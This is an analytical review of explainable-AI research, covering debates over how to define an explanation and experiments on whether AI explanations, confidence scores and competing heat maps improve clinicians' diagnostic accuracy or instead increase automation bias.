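A vote seems less able to settle what an explanation is, because people need explanations for different purposes. If "an account of which inputs matter most overall" gets more votes than "an account of what would have changed this result", which is what CK needed, the outcome mostly reflects the kind of work the voters do. Further rounds could make things worse, because they aim to reduce disagreement that reflects a real difference in needs. The organisers could avoid this by asking people to rate each definition for a stated purpose, which would produce a result closer to a typology than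 to a single winner.

The choice of voters is also a problem. Schneeberger and colleagues criticise the draft AI Act for giving people affected by AI decisions no new right to information, but their own ballot is open only to people who publish on XAI, which excludes most patients and rejected borrowers. Miller's objection to experts judging what helps lay users also applies here.

Courts may not pay much attention to the result either. In CK's case, the judges relied on the GDPR's wording, context and purpose, and cited no XAI research. A standards committee that has to write a definition from scratch seems more likely to use the result.

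*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic et al., 2023), a manifesto by 19 authors including Cabitza, Holzinger and Malgieri, lists 27 open problems in nine categories. They write that it is still unclear "how different terms should be used in the debate", how to evaluate XAI methods, and how XAI relates to trustworthiness.

The manifesto also describes the main goal of explanations as making a model understandable to its stakeholders. Cabitza could sign this even though his own definition doesn't require explanations to do that. Dun & Bradstreet and CK couldn't leave open whether an explanation must be understandable, because Dun & Bradstreet had to send CK one.

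## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A company can meet a legal duty to explain without improving anybody's decisions. Cabitza's group has run several experiments, mostly with doctors, to test whether explanations improve decisions. In most of them the researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often its advice and explanations were wrong.

### Cardiologists reading ECGs

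In the ECG experiment from *Painting the Black Box White*, 25 residents and 19 specialists from a hospital in Siena diagnosed 20 ECGs. The simulated AI advice was right for 70% of the ECGs. The cardiologist who wrote the explanations made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant, all on ECGs of medium or high difficulty. The first five ECGs came with correct advice and correct explanations, so that participants wouldn't start out distrusting the AI.

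Of the 44 participants, 21 worked "human-first". They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could revise the diagnosis, then saw the explanation and could revise it again. The other 23 worked "AI-first", seeing the advice together with the ECG. All participants gave a diagnosis just before and just after the explanation. The researchers used the changes between the two to measure technology dominance, the AI's influence on its users.

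Participants also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. People who gave the explanations high scores tended to trust the AI at the end (a correlation of 0.71). Their trust at the start correlated only weakly with the scores (0.27, not significant), so they probably didn't like the explanations just because they already trusted AI. But they may have liked the explanations because the AI's advice impressed them. Everyone received both advice and explanations, so the experiment can't separate their effects on trust.

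Quality scores also correlated with changes of decision (0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and a non-significant 0.39 for changes from right to wrong. This is weak evidence that well-liked explanations mislead doctors, but it gives no reason to rule that out.

Most worryingly, participants did not rate wrong explanations significantly lower than correct ones, even though the question about appropriateness was whether the explanation was plausible and correct. The effect size was 0.06, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the two sets of ratings. (The 2022 version of the paper gives 0.15, also not significant.) A doctor who can't tell sound explanations from unsound ones can't use explanations to check the advice. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe one way this could happen,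 in which a doctor accepts flawed advice because the explanation fits her own idea of the case, although the model behind it doesn't.

The participants knew that no patient could come to harm, so they might have read the explanations more carefully in a clinic. The researchers classify their explanations as justificatory and causal, so other kinds could have different effects.

### Did the diagnoses improve?

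*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of the same 44 ECG readers and adds an experiment with 12 radiologists and 240 knee MRI scans. The simulated advice on the knee scans was 80% accurate. Each radiologist worked human-first on half of the scans and AI-first on the other half. In each half, the advice came with a Grad-CAM heat map for 60 of the 120 scans.

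| Readers | No AI | Human-first, advice only | Human-first, with explanation | AI-first, advice only | AI-first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, less expert (4) | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee, more expert (8) | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

The advice helped, but adding explanations had no significant overall effect on accuracy in either experiment. The largest change was among the less expert radiologists who worked human-first. They got 84% right with advice alone and 73% with advice and a heat map, which was worse than they did with no AI. But there were only four of them, each condition used different scans, and the difference was not significant.

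The ECG readers who saw the advice first did much better than those who made their own diagnosis first. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that early advice might bias people. But the AI-first group never gave a diagnosis without advice, so nobody can check whether the two groups were equally skilled to begin with. In the knee experiment, where every radiologist worked in both orders, the gap was much smaller.

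Average accuracy can hide changes in both directions, so the researchers also looked at cases in which a human-first reader was right at the start and the AI was wrong. They calculated the share of these cases in which the reader stayed with the right diagnosis:

kept / (kept + abandoned)

In both experiments this share was significantly lower with explanations, which is a sign of automation bias. In the ECG experiment, explanations also made readers more willing to give up a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, though some of this effect may have come from the extra chance they gave readers to change their minds. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

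Some simple arithmetic shows why that would do little for accuracy. Suppose that an explanation raises the chance that a doctor switches to the AI's answer by the same amount *d* whenever they disagree. If the AI is right in a share *a* of all cases, and the doctor was right in a share *h* before seeing the explanation, accuracy changes by

*d* × (*a* − *h*)

An explanation that merely persuades helps the doctor on cases that only the AI had right and hurts her on cases that only she had right, so it benefits doctors who are worse than the AI and harms those who are better. The human-first ECG results roughly fit this pattern. After seeing the AI's advice, the novices were seven points below the AI and the experts were two points below it. The novices gained four points from the explanations and the experts gained one.

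Copying all of the advice doesn't explain the 73% in the knee experiment, because a radiologist who did that would have scored about 80%. Either the heat maps were more persuasive when the advice was wrong, or the figure is partly due to chance.

### The white-box paradox

Cabitza's group calls such disappointing outcomes the white-box paradox, but its papers use the term differently. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* counts any "null or detrimental effect" of explanations. *Painting the Black Box White* applies the term to explanations that seem good, for example because they are clear and reassuring, but mislead people. By 2024 the group had narrowed it to cases where a plausible explanation convinces someone to follow wrong advice. Fregosi adds that the paradox arises because people trust a system too much when they think they can see how it works.

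The ECG accuracy figures fit the broadest description of the paradox but not the narrowest, because they show no harm. The narrowest description is more useful because an explanation that changes nothing is wasted effort but hardly a paradox, and because researchers can measure harm by counting how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading an explanation.

### Right advice with bad reasons

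The narrow description leaves out the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because of a bad explanation. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) tested this on 22 master's students of AI, who solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, it correctly picked "flowers" as the word that didn't belong, but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

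The AI's answers were right for 13 puzzles and wrong for six. Seven of the right answers had good explanations, and the other six had misleading ones like the one about colours. All the wrong answers had misleading explanations. When the AI was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading. The effect was large. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Misleading explanations reduced weaker students' accuracy more.

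The researchers call this the XAI halo effect, in which a flawed explanation makes people wary and they discard good advice. But misleading explanations did not significantly reduce the students' confidence, so the researchers conclude that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong. It is hard to see how they could have become wary without noticing a problem. Perhaps some followed the bad reasoning to a different answer.

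Students who did become suspicious were behaving sensibly, because every good explanation came with a right answer but only six of the 12 misleading ones did. The experiment had no condition with advice but no explanation, so it shows that bad explanations are worse than good ones but can't show whether they are worse than none. The researchers recommend that XAI systems give no explanation when the AI's confidence in its advice is low.

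### Results from other groups

Results from larger experiments are also mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites one in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The advice and the explanations together produced this drop, so it doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse. But the result is evidence against the hope that doctors will catch an AI's errors if they see its reasons.

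According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that explanations of skin diagnoses increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Digital Health Insights reported the same pattern in August 2026 from a study of explanations by large language models. AI predictions alone improved diagnostic accuracy by 25.8%, and predictions with explanations improved it by 17.7%, but the difference was not significant.

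The format of an explanation also matters. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best format, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

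### Showing the case for both diagnoses

If explanations make advice more persuasive, one remedy is to explain the alternative too. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues tried this with 16 clinicians and 18 spinal X-rays chosen because they were hard to read. The clinicians first decided alone whether a vertebra was fractured. They then saw two heat maps, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", and could change their minds. The AI recommended neither. The researchers compare the clinician to a judge who hears both parties, and hope that having to choose will keep doctors thinking and make them feel that the decision is theirs.

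Fregosi, who worked on the experiment, says that the two explanations aren't necessarily factual, because each is meant to argue for one diagnosis as persuasively as possible. Since the diagnoses conflict, at least one explanation must support a wrong one. This would be a serious fault in an ordinary explanation, but here the clinician knows that both can't be right.

Accuracy with the two maps was no worse than without them, and it improved significantly among experienced clinicians (p = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians did not become significantly more accurate, possibly because weighing two explanations took too much effort. This is a drawback, since AI advice often helps novices most. The study also had no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without the maps, so the second look may explain some of the improvement. It did not compare the two maps with an ordinary recommendation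 either.

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, a follow-up by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, does make that comparison. Doctors and medical students get ordinary recommendations for five cases and competing diagnoses for another five. Some participants get both diagnoses from a single AI, while others see two AIs each argue for one. The participants also answer 22 questions about whether they felt influenced, responsible and in charge of their decisions. Everyone does the ordinary cases first, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025.

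### Reliability metadata

In a 2026 letter, *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli go further and propose that XAI should mostly stop giving doctors post-hoc explanations. They argue that doctors mainly need help judging whether they can rely on a particular piece of advice, and give three examples of information that would help.

One is a calibrated confidence score. A score is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

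P(advice is right | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*

If an ECG tool gives a confidence of 80% for each of a hundred recordings, its advice should be right for about 80 of them. A doctor could then accept "atrial fibrillation, 98%" fairly quickly and spend longer on "atrial fibrillation, 55%".

Another is an alert that a case is unlike the data the model learned from. A tool trained only on adults' ECGs might give this alert for a child. The last example is a set of reference cases that the doctor can compare with the patient's. If the most similar earlier recordings did not show atrial fibrillation, she has reason to doubt the advice.

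Explanations that make doctors follow all advice more often can't improve the accuracy of a doctor who is as accurate as the AI. Good reliability metadata would improve it, because she would follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

There is some evidence that this works for confidence scores. Fregosi reports a study with Cabitza in which well-calibrated scores significantly improved accuracy and also reduced both automation bias and the tendency to stick with a wrong first answer. Badly calibrated scores led people to follow wrong advice or ignore right advice, so reliability metadata can mislead people much as explanations can.

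Errors in a confidence score may also be harder to detect. A doctor who reads that P waves are missing can look for them on the recording, but she cannot tell from the recording that "80%" should have been "60%". Even a score that is calibrated overall can be wrong for some patients. If a tool states 80% for equal numbers of men and women, and is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, its score is correct on average but too low for the men and too high for the women. Hospitals would have to check calibration separately for the groups of patients they treat.

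### Is reliability metadata a kind of explanation?

Under the 2023 definition, most of the reliability metadata would count as explanation, although the letter's title contrasts the two. A confidence score describes the advice, and reference cases enrich it, so both are meta-outputs. Fregosi calls confidence scores a common "explanatory strategy". *Painting the Black Box White* had already called for a broader concept of explainability that would include the probability that the system is right and how similar a case is to earlier ones.

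The typology's question about the explanandum is more informative. A confidence score is closest to a justification, like the ECG text about P waves, except that its reason comes from the tool's past performance rather than from medicine. The tool's overall accuracy, printed in a manual, would give a similar reason, but it probably wouldn't be an explanation under the definition because no XAI system produces it.

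In the letter, Cabitza and Parimbelli use "explanation" more narrowly than Cabitza did in 2023. They want to rename XAI "eXtended and eXplorable AI", which would at least remove the apparent contradiction of an explainable AI that doesn't explain. Under the 2023 definition, they are proposing to replace one kind of explanation with another.

### In defence of post-hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations are worth keeping. Critics say they can't help because they only approximate what the black box does. The paper responds that human experts' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgments either, and that people rely on those explanations anyway.

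Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with AI advice and heat maps than with the advice alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Persuasion alone couldn't produce this pattern, which Cabitza and Parimbelli hope to get from reliability metadata. The study shows that heat maps can work, but it doesn't explain why they worked there and not in the knee experiment.

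Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They argue that doctors who can do this have some understanding of the model. An explanation may not prove that an output is right, but it can be part of a doctor's evidence, along with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it tends to fail.

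They accept that explanations can cause overreliance, but reply that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence too. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question but can't ask a heat map one. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues' reasons are worth listening to, whereas the ECG readers couldn't reliably tell good explanations from bad ones.

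The practical suggestions are stronger. Developers could make doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it. They could also show several explanations or recommendations instead of one. Hatherley and colleagues take this idea partly from Cabitza's work on "frictional AI", which deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thinking. In the knee experiment, heat maps did worst when radiologists had already made a diagnosis, which is a reason for caution about having doctors record their judgment first.

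Hatherley and colleagues would combine explanations with information about reliability, while Cabitza and Parimbelli would put reliability first. An experiment could compare these approaches by giving doctors the same advice with a heat map, a calibrated score, both, or neither.
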